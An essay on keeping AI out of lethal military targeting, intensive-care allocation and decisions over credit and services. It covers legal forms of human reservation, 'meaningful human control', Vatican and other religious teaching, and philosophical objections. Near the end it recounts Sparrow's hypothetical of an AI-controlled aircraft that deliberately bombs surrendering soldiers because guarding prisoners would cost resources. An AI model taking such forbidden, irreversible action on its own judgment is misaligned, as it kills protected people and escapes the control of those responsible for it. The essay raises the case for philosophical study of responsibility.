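# Keeping AI out of lethal military decisions, health-care allocation and the distribution of goods

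## What it means to reserve a decision for people

A reserved decision is one that some rule or principle requires a person to make, however capable machines are. Arguments about AI and reserved decisions have centered on three domains: whom to kill in war, who gets scarce medical care, and who gets money and goods. The second and third are both cases of allocation, which means deciding who receives something when there is not enough for everyone who needs or wants it. The three domains belong together because the decisions are grave and often irreversible, and because they affect people who did not choose the machine, such as a patient whose insurer screens claims with software or a family living beside a building that an army's software has flagged.

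The idea is older than AI. Article 12 of the 1947 constitution of Bremen, a German state, reads "Man outranks technology and machines". In *Germany*, a chapter on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) connect this principle with the fact that most German e-government laws still leave the use of electronic procedures voluntary. The principle does not specify which machines it covers or how much a person has to do to outrank one.

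### The kinds of system

Four kinds of system come up in these disputes, and people often argue about one while picturing another. One example will serve for all of them. A hospital has a single free intensive-care bed and two patients who will both die without it. The older patient has a 60 per cent chance of surviving with the bed, and perhaps ten more years of life if she does. The younger has a 40 per cent chance, and perhaps forty more years. (The numbers are invented.)

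A fixed formula is the simplest system. For example, a hospital might assign points for each failing organ and give the bed to the patient with the lower total. Anyone can check the result by hand. A learned score comes from software that fits a statistical model to the records of thousands of past patients and uses it to score new ones. The fitting process sets the weight of each blood test, but a person still chooses what the model should predict. That target is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé draws the same distinction in *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), separating rule-based systems, which deduce a result from stated rules, from statistical ones, which generalise from examples.

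An optimiser selects an action instead of only producing a score. Its builders give it an objective function, which is the quantity it must maximise or minimise. If the objective is to save the most lives, the older patient gets the bed, because their chance of survival is 0.6 and the younger patient's is 0.4. If it is to save the most years of life, the younger patient gets the bed, because 0.4 × 40 years gives 16 expected years, while the older patient's 0.6 × 10 years gives 6. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the moral disagreement is entirely about which objective to use, and a programmer may have chosen it without asking a doctor.

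The newest kind is the language-model agent, which takes an instruction in ordinary words and carries it out in a series of steps, such as reading the notes, ordering a test and messaging the bed manager. It can be hard to find the rule an agent is applying. If the instruction is to "make good use of the bed", the model's training determines whether it favours saving the most lives or the most years of life.

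### Four forms of reservation

The strictest form keeps AI out of the task altogether. The doctors on duty examine both patients and argue, and one of them decides without seeing predicted survival rates. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, took something close to this position in 1976. Ponce Solé repeats Weizenbaum's list of roles that only humans should fill, which includes soldiers, judges, police officers, therapists and customer service representatives. This form is hard to apply because the boundary of the task is unclear. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) observe in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that intensive-care units have practised a kind of algorithmic medicine for decades, so a hospital that wanted no AI near the bed would have to decide whether to allow much of the equipment it already owns. Also, if the survival estimates of 60 and 40 are good, doctors who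 refuse to look at them will sometimes choose badly by their own standards.

In the next form, an AI decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. Here the physician sees both percentages, perhaps with a recommendation, and signs the order. How much of the decision this reserves for people depends on how much weight they should give to a machine's advice, a question that Sparrow and Hatherley think philosophers have neglected. The software is useful only if the physician gives its advice some weight, but if she always follows it, her only role is to sign the order.

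European law has already dealt with the second possibility. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and automation authorised by law. The German company Schufa sells credit scores to banks, where a clerk formally decides on the loan. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as the automated decision when it largely determines the refusal. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer welcome the aim but report one commentator's complaint that people refused credit may end up with weaker protection, because whether a human took part is fairly objective, while whether the human had significant influence is hard to prove. By the court's reasoning, a hospital where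 the physician nearly always confirms the software's choice no longer fits this form, even if its written policy hasn't changed.

In the third form, people set the rule and the machine applies it. The hospital, or a parliament, decides in advance that the patient more likely to survive gets the bed, and the software then assigns beds without a person approving each assignment. German administrative law permits something like this within narrow limits. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room for judgment about whether the legal conditions apply). Tax assessment is well suited to automation because it is routine, though an official still steps in when an individual case requires it. Police decisions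 are a poor fit because their fairness depends on examining each situation.

Automating the decision about the bed would fail the German test as long as doctors have any discretion over it. A legislature could remove that discretion by writing a complete rule, but software must not remove it unannounced. Ponce Solé treats that as a legal wrong in itself, known as fettering, in which an authority that the law told to use judgment binds itself to follow a program. He also wants parliament to authorise any automation of discretionary decisions, under the motto "no automation without representation". People set the rule when the system uses a fixed formula, but with a learned score they set only the target, and the rule that separates two patients comes from the data. A Catalan statute that Ponce Solé cites confines automated administrative action to acts that programmers can base on objective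 criteria and parameters, and it is not obvious that a learned score would qualify.

In the loosest form, the machine decides and a person can overturn the result on appeal. The UK has moved its general law in this direction. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that let organisations automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected, hear their representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The EU has not followed. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, but a draft compromise among the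 member states appears to have dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

Even under the British rules, allocating an intensive-care bed is a special case because it relies on health data. The rules still ban wholly automated decisions based on sensitive data unless the patient explicitly consents, which an unconscious patient cannot do, or the decision has a basis in law or contract and there is a substantial public interest. An appeal must also be decided in time to help. A benefit office can pay arrears, but a patient who is denied a bed may die before his family wins a review. The right of appeal is therefore worth much less in intensive care than in welfare, and it is worth nothing to someone whom a weapon has already hit.

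### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch (2012), writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups by level of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so without any human input. An autonomous weapon system usually means one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention once someone has activated it.

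The same terms apply in a hospital. A doctor is in the loop if the software cannot assign a bed until she approves its proposal, and on the loop if the software sends for a patient while she watches and can stop the transfer. Appeal differs from being on the loop because the person appealing cannot stop the action and can only ask someone to undo it.

These labels guarantee little unless the person also has time to decide. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a true in-the-loop system as one in which actions come slowly enough for the human to understand the current state and evaluate each recommendation, which suits planning a trajectory better than steering. Existing air defences allow much less time. Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response a split second after detecting a rocket, and the operator must decide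 at once whether to fire. Operators of the American C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, have half a second to veto, according to the robotic-warfare expert Peter Singer, who added that few were willing to challenge the machine. Human Rights Watch classed such defences as automatic rather than fully autonomous, but its definitions count a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is limited enough.

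Another problem, besides time, is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It threatens every arrangement in which a person checks a machine, and experimenters have measured it in several settings.

EU lawmakers tried to write the remedy into the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 14 required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that these overseers also have enough training, support and authority. But an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III,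 the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The best-known phrase in the field, "meaningful human control", began as a complaint about a vague promise. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as only "a small technical step", and an entirely legal one if the system could assess the laws of war properly. Article 36, a small British campaign group, noticed the mismatch. In *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, the group asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks.

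The paper set out what the adjective requires. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. This last requirement is meant to prevent what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because a machine made the decision. The paper called setting a mission's parameters in advance "clearly not sufficient". Article 36 was therefore ruling out the third form of reservation described above for attacks, and most of the second if the human adds nothing. On the second form, a briefing by Article 36 (2015) said that control has to involve more than a person pressing a button when a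 computer prompts them.

The phrase caught on quickly but lost some precision. Within months Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people must "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. His version didn't mention individual attacks, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, later pointed out that without those words nobody could tell whether the human was supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. The difference is large, because a commander who understands a weapon thoroughly and switches it on for a week controls the weapon but may know nothing about a particular target it hits.

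Some military researchers object to the phrase for the opposite reason, that it is too demanding. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines the older concept broadly, as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. It finds it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them to meet that requirement, and proposes replacing "control" with "command". The tension is real, but the campaigners at Article 36 were aware of it and were asking states to give up some of the speed of autonomy.

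Outside weapons, human control is meaningful when the person has the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome, not just to approve it formally. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses a similar phrase. It defines a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation what qualifies. For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much weaker test. A decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if the human never uses that opportunity.

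### Objections that last and objections that expire

Some objections to letting software decide are contingent, because they rest on faults that better software could remove. Others are objections of principle, which would remain even if the software were better than the best physician or the most careful soldier on every measure.

Both sorts appear in the 2013 argument over British weapons. The Ministry of Defence saw the problem as contingent. It considered telling soldiers from civilians, and judging whether civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain, "particularly difficult for a machine to solve", but in 2011 it thought adequate AI would probably arrive in less than 15 years. Article 36 objected to the word "solve", arguing that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. In its view, individual people make that judgment, others dispute it, and the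 law of war grows out of the disputes. It also argued that people's compliance sustains the law only because they could have chosen otherwise, and that nobody wants to build a weapon that is free to choose war crimes. Machine judgment would therefore change what the law is, "regardless" of how well the machine performed. In IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, the group's director, Thomas Nash, said that giving a machine the power to decide who lives or dies "crosses a fundamental moral line".

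Many objections presented as matters of principle depend on predictions about what AI can do. Ponce Solé defends a "reserve of humanity", a class of discretionary official decisions that no machine may take alone, and says that it rests on legal rather than technical considerations. Yet two of his main arguments are that AI has no empathy and that it cannot reason by abduction, which means forming a hypothesis to explain an observation. His example of abduction is working out why a light has failed, and language models now do that sort of thing routinely, so the argument largely no longer holds. The empathy argument is stronger if it means that a machine must actually feel something than if it means only that the machine must notice what a person would notice. His remaining argument, that citizens have a right to a hearing before an authority decides against them, does not depend on the state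 of the technology in the same way, but it still requires showing that only a human can give a hearing.

Human Rights Watch made both sorts of objection in 2012 without separating them. Its claim that robots could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter is a forecast about technology. Its worry that governments will go to war more readily once their own troops are safe is harder to classify, because it gets stronger as the machines improve. But it applies equally to drones with human pilots, so it is more an objection to waging war without risk to one's own troops than to letting machines decide.

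Whether objections are contingent or principled affects what a rule should look like. If all of someone's objections are contingent, they should accept a rule that reserves the decision for people only until the software passes an agreed test, and they should be able to name that test. Someone who objects on principle wants a reservation with no end date, and has to defend it even when the machine would have saved more patients.

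## What religious bodies have said about war, treatment and goods

Two Vatican documents apply an objection of principle to all three domains. The first, *Antiqua et Nova*, is a note from two dicasteries, or departments of the Church's central administration, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it in January 2025. His successor, Leo XIV, took up the same questions in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is a formal letter of papal teaching. Catholics owe an encyclical more deference than a departmental note. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* calls the step from one to the other a leap, because the encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching. Neither document has legal force over a government or an army, though the Church runs thousands of hospitals that are supposed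 to follow its teaching.

### The argument

The reasoning in the two documents comes to roughly this:

1. Whether to kill someone, or to leave someone without treatment, is a question for moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment takes a conscience, personal responsibility and the ability to recognise other people as people.
3. Machines have none of these. They calculate.
4. So a machine cannot make the judgment that these decisions need, and people may not hand the decisions to it.

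The Holy See, the Church's central government and diplomatic representative, stated the second and third steps in nearly those words in a position paper of 19 November 2026. It told a UN weapons conference that machines only calculate and that "moral judgement cannot be reduced to a calculation", according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026).

The dicasteries had made this argument at greater length. They describe a moral agent as someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences, and they say only a human being can hear and follow a conscience. They borrow a distinction from Francis between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference, while people can also decide "in their hearts". On this view, software in the hospital with one free bed can rank the two patients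 by their chances, but it does not understand that one of them is going to die.

The third step is a claim about the nature of AI rather than a forecast about technology. The dicasteries write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which sounds like an objection that better software could remove. But they add in a footnote that even if a future artificial general intelligence appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". Leo argues the same in paragraph 99 of the encyclical, where he writes that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. Benchmark results are irrelevant to this claim, which depends on an account of the mind that many people don't share. The dicasteries base their account on the belief that a person is a unity of body and soul, made in the image of God.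 Anyone who thinks that a machine could in principle have experiences will not accept the third step.

The step from "cannot judge morally" to "may not decide" also needs defending. Suppose two patients have identical prospects and the hospital draws lots for the bed. A lottery cannot judge morally either, yet many people think it a fair way to settle a tie, because the staff chose to use it and can say why. A hospital could likewise argue that doctors and ethicists chose its software's objective function and that the program only applies it. The Vatican's best reply is probably that a lottery does not assess how much either patient deserves the bed. In paragraphs 102 to 105 of the encyclical, Leo XIV objects to algorithms that select who is worthy, with nobody answerable for the selection and no way to appeal. That reply works against a learned score that ranks applicants by merit, but it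 is weaker against a simple published rule, such as first come, first served, run on a computer.

The dicasteries make two claims about responsibility that are in tension. They write that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. If so, there is no responsibility gap in the strict sense, because someone is always to blame. But they also write that when a system learns and nobody can follow how it reached a result, it becomes difficult to determine who is responsible. The second claim describes a practical problem, in which someone is responsible but a court or a bereaved family can't identify them. Better records and clearer job descriptions would reduce that problem, so this part of the case depends more on circumstances than the part about conscience.

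Both documents also trace the handing over of such decisions to what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone settle human questions. In the dicasteries' summary, a person who thinks this way sees every problem as solvable by technological means, and sets dignity and fraternity aside when they slow things down. This is why the Vatican doesn't treat a more accurate machine as an answer to its objection. Accuracy counts as a gain only once someone has settled what the machine is for, and the Vatican's complaint is that nobody asked that question. The dicasteries write that people must never violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency, which a hospital manager could accept and still want shorter waiting lists.

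### Killing

The demand is strictest for war. The dicasteries repeat Francis's statement to the G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." They back his call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, beginning with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control".

The dicasteries add two arguments that do not depend on what goes on inside the machine. The first is that, as Francis had observed, fighting by remote control makes people less aware of the devastation and of their own responsibility for it, and the dicasteries expect autonomous weapons to make this worse. The second is that Catholic teaching allows war only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence, and a weapon that makes war easier to wage also makes it easier to resort to war before the other options have run out. The dicasteries also fear an arms race,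 and consider it a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of destruction on a large scale. They do not ask armies to give up AI, but they want the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for AI in armaments.

Leo XIV widened the prohibition in paragraphs 197 to 200 of the encyclical, where he rules out entrusting machines with any decision that is lethal *or otherwise irreversible*. The added words apply well beyond war. Refusing a patient an intensive-care bed is irreversible if the patient dies without it, but refusing credit usually isn't, since the bank can reconsider.

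The same paragraphs do not ask engineers to keep ethics out of the software. In paragraph 198 Leo still sees value in building sound judgment into AI. That may look inconsistent in someone who denies that machines can judge, but it follows from how people use them. A system that only recommends targets still determines which buildings an officer looks at, and it is better if the system has been designed to leave out a school. (On the Vatican's view the officer then has to do the judging, however good the list is.)

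When Leo returned to these paragraphs in October 2026, he asked for human control that is effective, informed and responsible. "Effective" and "informed" cover the authority and knowledge that meaningful control requires, and "responsible" means that someone must also answer for the result. None of the three terms sets a minimum time for the decision. An officer with twenty seconds per target could be responsible on paper, because the officer's name is on the form, without being informed at all.

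### Treatment

The dicasteries are nearly as strict about medicine, but there they prohibit ever delegating treatment decisions to AI. They write in paragraph 74 that these decisions "must always remain with the human person", because health workers are accountable for their patients' wellbeing, which obliges them to use all their skill and intelligence, and because patients have to give informed consent. They welcome AI that helps with diagnosis, offers new treatments or brings care to isolated people, but they object to AI that replaces the relationship between patient and carer, partly because it would leave sick people lonelier.

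Read literally, paragraph 74 rules out devices that nobody wants to ban. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds when the rhythm turns dangerous. It decides on treatment in the ordinary sense, and the patient would die if it had to ask a cardiologist first. The sensible reading is that the doctor and the patient made the decision when they agreed to implant it. But that reading also allows people to set a rule and have a machine apply it, so the dicasteries should explain which rules are acceptable. Consent might be part of the explanation, since the patient with the defibrillator agreed to that device, while a patient whom triage software ranks second has not agreed to anything.

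In paragraph 75, the dicasteries reject using AI to decide who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency", and call this a particularly problematic case of the technocratic paradigm. This rules out ranking patients by expected cost alone, but the word "predominantly" seems to let a health service weigh cost alongside need. The dicasteries give no threshold between the two.

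That sentence also contains two separate complaints, one about who decides and one about the criterion they use. A committee of accountants that allocated beds by cost per patient would violate the criterion even if no AI were involved. A program that ranked patients purely by medical need would meet the criterion but might still break the rule in the previous paragraph.

Of the two invented patients who need the same bed, the older is more likely to survive and the younger has more years to gain. The dicasteries quote a principle that using resources well means "not penalizing the most fragile". Maximising years of life penalises the older patient for her age, while maximising lives saved penalises the younger one for being sicker. The principle excludes some criteria, such as ability to pay, but leaves doctors to argue about which of these patients is more fragile.

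The dicasteries warn that errors in a biased medical AI tool can multiply, so that individual injustices grow into social inequality through a "domino effect". They also warn of a "medicine for the rich", in which AI steers prevention and lifestyle care towards people who already have good doctors and good food. Both objections depend on how a tool works in practice, and a hospital could test for either.

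### Services, credit and other goods

The dicasteries use weaker wording for money and access to services. In paragraph 94 they discuss social scoring, by which they mean using AI to evaluate people on their behaviour, characteristics or history. Quoting Francis, they write that "we should be *cautious* about delegating judgments to algorithms" in social and economic decisions (emphasis added). That word stops short of a prohibition, and they did not use it for weapons or treatment.

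They urge caution partly for familiar reasons: data about people may be collected covertly and may carry the prejudices of the society that produced it. Their less familiar reason is mercy. They write that a person's past behaviour should not deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms must not push out compassion, forgiveness and "the hope that people are able to change". Taken strictly, this would condemn much human lending as well as credit scoring, because a bank manager who has known an applicant for twenty years also relies almost entirely on past behaviour.

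Leo is concerned about people who cannot contest decisions made by algorithms. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026, he spoke of "very troubling accounts" of algorithms that block access to healthcare, employment and security using data tainted by prejudice, and of "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made" (Holy See Press Office, 2026). In the encyclical he asks that automated decisions about services and credit be subject to oversight and appeal, with a responsible person whom the applicant can identify, but he does not ask for a ban on such decisions.

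Those conditions allow the loosest form of reservation, in which a machine decides and a person can overturn the result. Irreversibility would explain why Leo accepts this for the distribution of goods but not for killing. But a family that loses its housing benefit may be on the street before a tribunal hears its case. By the encyclical's own test, some welfare decisions belong in the same category as allocating hospital beds and launching missiles.

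The dicasteries also write that AI could help organisations in this domain find people in need and counter discrimination, and their pages on war describe no comparable use. A charity that uses a model to locate hungry households is doing something they encourage, but the caution in paragraph 94 applies once the model starts deciding which of those households deserve food.

### From August to November 2026

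The Vatican added to this position several times in the months before the UN weapons conference in Geneva. In July it had already promoted a declaration in Rome that proposed limits on military AI and progress towards nuclear disarmament, according to InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026).

On 28 August Pope Leo XIV received the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, a body concerned with how governments run public services. He told them that "one of the serious problems today" is that people are entrusting decisions about human life to machines. Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*, counted this as his second warning about AI in a week. The audience is notable because administrators decide who gets benefits, permits and care, and do not usually choose military targets.

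Leo XIV made the fullest of these statements on 30 October, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to a meeting organised by the Vatican's academy for bioethics. He said that the future of AI is not predetermined, so people may refuse some of its applications. He described machines as instruments and warned that giving them rights or legal personality would risk hiding human responsibility and leaving injured people to face "an entity without a face". He also said that certain decisions must never be delegated and that the benefits of AI should reach those who most need them. The principles are mostly known already, he argued, but the world lacks institutions able to apply them, which he called perhaps the most urgent challenge of all.

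The third point went further than the encyclical's best-known sentences about weapons. Leo gave the examples of a person on a list of suspects and a person in a border-control database, each of whom could become a mere piece of data. He then mentioned decisions about life, *freedom* and the use of force together. On that view, the problem begins when someone is put on the list, well before anyone acts on it.

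The Italian text calls for *controllo umano*, which *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes in English as "human oversight". *Controllo* can mean either control or checking. "Oversight" is less demanding than "control", because it may mean no more than a human on the loop. In the November paper that diplomats received, the Holy See used "control" in English, asking that decisions about life and death stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

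Leo also repeated his statement in the encyclical that AI must be "disarmed", and encouraged the states going to Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The Holy See turned this into a two-stage proposal, set out in InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). States would first agree to a moratorium, then negotiate a binding treaty. The treaty would prohibit systems that select people as targets or could cause accidental victims, and would regulate the rest. The Holy See also revived its 2021 idea of an international organisation to supervise AI development.

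The first prohibition is fairly clear and leaves many systems outside it. An interceptor selects incoming rockets as its targets, so it would presumably be among the systems that states regulate. The second prohibition is much less clear. Almost any weapon, including a rifle, can cause accidental victims, and so can falling debris from an intercepted rocket. Unless the drafters add a threshold of probability or scale, the second clause would prohibit most of the systems that the treaty is supposed to leave open to regulation.

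### Other traditions

Outside the Catholic Church, few religious bodies have addressed all three domains, and some have addressed only weapons.

The document closest in scope to the Vatican's comes from American evangelicals. In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which dozens of pastors and scholars signed. Each of its twelve articles states what the signatories affirm and what they deny. On war, they deny that people can delegate moral culpability to AI, which resembles the Vatican's view, but they draw a different rule from it. They accept that AI may reduce loss of life and protect non-combatants, and they require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. Because review can happen afterwards,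 a weapon that fired by itself and sent a full log to a board of officers the next morning could arguably comply, provided that people accepted full responsibility for what it did.

On treatment, the evangelicals hold that utilitarian ways of distributing health care should not override the dignity of human life. This is close to paragraph 75 of *Antiqua et Nova*, and equally unspecific about which methods would do so. They address money and goods only indirectly, in a general article on bias that calls for continual human oversight. The article also makes the fair point, which the Vatican emphasizes less, that AI can help identify bias in *human* decisions.

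The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of about 350 mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches, has focused on war. It supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons and has published a guide to help congregations campaign for one. In 2023 its central committee voiced concern about the unregulated development of AI in general. That concern may well cover the use of AI in hospitals and benefit offices, but the council's practical demands have been about weapons.

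The *Rome Call for AI Ethics* is the widest agreement and the least specific. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched it in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. It commits signatories to six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023. Representatives of eleven religions, including Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs, met in Hiroshima in July 2024, and more of them signed there. Pope Francis sent a message urging a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the six principles contain no such ban and reserve no decision for a person. They apply most directly to services and goods, where impartiality and a duty to explain decisions would help a rejected applicant. The Hiroshima signatures are therefore not eleven religions' endorsement of the Vatican's position on killing, even if many signatories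 agree with it.

Fewer statements come from just one of these traditions. In Judaism, the law committee of the American Conservative movement approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins in 2019, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. Nevins works from Jewish law on liability for damage, so the ruling relies more on responsibility than on the nature of the machine's mind. Among Buddhists, the lay movement Soka Gakkai International has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and its late president Daisaku Ikeda used his annual peace proposals to call for a treaty banning them. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads a peace forum in Abu Dhabi, made the most prominent Muslim commitment to date by signing the Rome Call, and the content of that commitment comes from the Call.

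### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that keeping machines out could cause more deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot 5 drivers in every 10,000 and a machine would wrongly shoot 2. Reserving the decision for soldiers would then mean 3 more innocent people killed per 10,000 cars, and it would be hard to justify those deaths to their families by saying that a human conscience was involved.

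The dicasteries' first reply is that responsibility means care for others, and is "more than simply accounting for results achieved". On this view the three deaths are not the only thing to weigh, which will persuade few people who don't already think so. Their second reply is that autonomous weapons make war easier to choose. If a machine halves the civilian deaths in each battle but there are twice as many battles, the total stays the same. Autonomous weapons could well make war easier to choose, but the dicasteries don't estimate the size of the effect, and their own example of detachment from killing is the remotely controlled weapon, which has a human pilot.

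The size of the loss also depends on what the rule forbids. The Holy See's proposal leaves room for defences against rockets, where speed matters most, and a doctor who must make the decision may still look at the software's prediction. The remaining loss comes from human decisions that are worse than the machine's would have been, and the Vatican is prepared to accept that loss in war.

A second dispute is within the Church. InfoVaticana reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia in the week of the Geneva conference, said that the Pope considers just war theory outdated. Many Catholics find that alarming. The Catechism lists conditions for legitimate military defence, including that other means have failed and that force will not produce evils worse than the one it removes. These Catholics ask how a bishop could distinguish a criminal war from a defensive one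 without such conditions.

The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) opens with Thomas Aquinas's insistence on making distinctions before ruling on what is permissible. A useful distinction here is between just war theory's rules on when a state may go to war and its rules on how it may fight. The rules on how to fight, which cover sparing civilians and proportionate force, are now international law and bind armies regardless of the Pope's view of the theory. In Geneva, the Holy See confined itself to these rules. It argued that applying them takes "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues, and it did not question the right to armed defence.

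Still, the argument for human control is weaker without the first part of the theory. The dicasteries' point about war as a last resort comes from that part, and the case for reserving the decision to kill assumes that a person could sometimes make it rightly. If hardly any modern war can be just, then firing is wrong whether a soldier or a machine does it, and the soldier's conscience matters less than the Vatican's paper for Geneva implies. Leo may hold that wars are unjust as a rule and that human control limits the harm while they last. That position is coherent, but more modest than a claim about the unique dignity of human judgment.

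The last complaint, that the Vatican repeats secular policy in religious language, has some merit. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, wrote jointly in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. They had been asking for specific prohibitions and restrictions since 2023, as Silverman reports, and the Holy See's treaty would likewise prohibit some systems and regulate others. European data-protection law included a right to human review for services and credit years before the encyclical.

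The Holy See has asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so the borrowing did not all go one way. The Church would also hope for overlap, because it teaches that people can reach moral truths by reason without sharing its faith, and because a proposal that only Catholics could accept would be useless at a UN conference. But the religious premises change the policy in at least one respect, since the Vatican would still object to the weapons if they improved. A diplomat negotiating a review clause with the Vatican can therefore expect disagreement about what the review should determine.

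## Philosophical arguments for and against machine decisions over lives

The Vatican's argument from conscience depends on a view of the human person that many people don't hold. Secular philosophers have tried to reach a similar conclusion without that view, and their arguments have to hold even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do.

In a hypothetical case, an army must decide 1,000 times whether to strike a suspected fighter. Its officers would wrongly attack 50 people they had no right to attack, while a machine would make 20 such errors. Reserving the decision for officers, however good the machine becomes, would then mean accepting 30 more wrongful strikes.

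### Tasks that computers ought not to have

Joseph Weizenbaum came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed statements back into questions. Users confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought that similar programs might one day treat patients, which appalled him. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book's subject as the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

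Weizenbaum did not argue that AI was impossible. He argued that judging a defendant or treating a troubled patient takes wisdom and compassion, and that people acquire these by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and ties to other people. A computer may become very intelligent, but it has had no such life, so people should not give it work that depends on having had one. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises this as a distinction between deciding, which is computation, and choosing, which takes judgment. (Pope Francis uses the same two words the other way round.)

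Weizenbaum is less convincing about which tasks computers should not be given. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, picks out two of his tests. Weizenbaum would have people refuse anything that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. He would also have them refuse anything with irreversible side effects that can't be entirely foreseen, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes thinks the argument weakens here. The examples have also aged badly, since researchers now connect computers to human brains to help paralysed people, and most phones recognise speech. The second test fits killing, but it also fits a great deal of technology that people want to keep.

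Weizenbaum also moves between two versions of his claim. In one passage he writes that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That objection would no longer hold if someone found out how. Elsewhere he insists that the abilities of computers are irrelevant, because respect, understanding and love are not technical problems. This is an objection of principle, but he mostly asserts it and expects decent readers to agree.

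### Nobody to blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this deliberately, having recognized that they want to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI does it.

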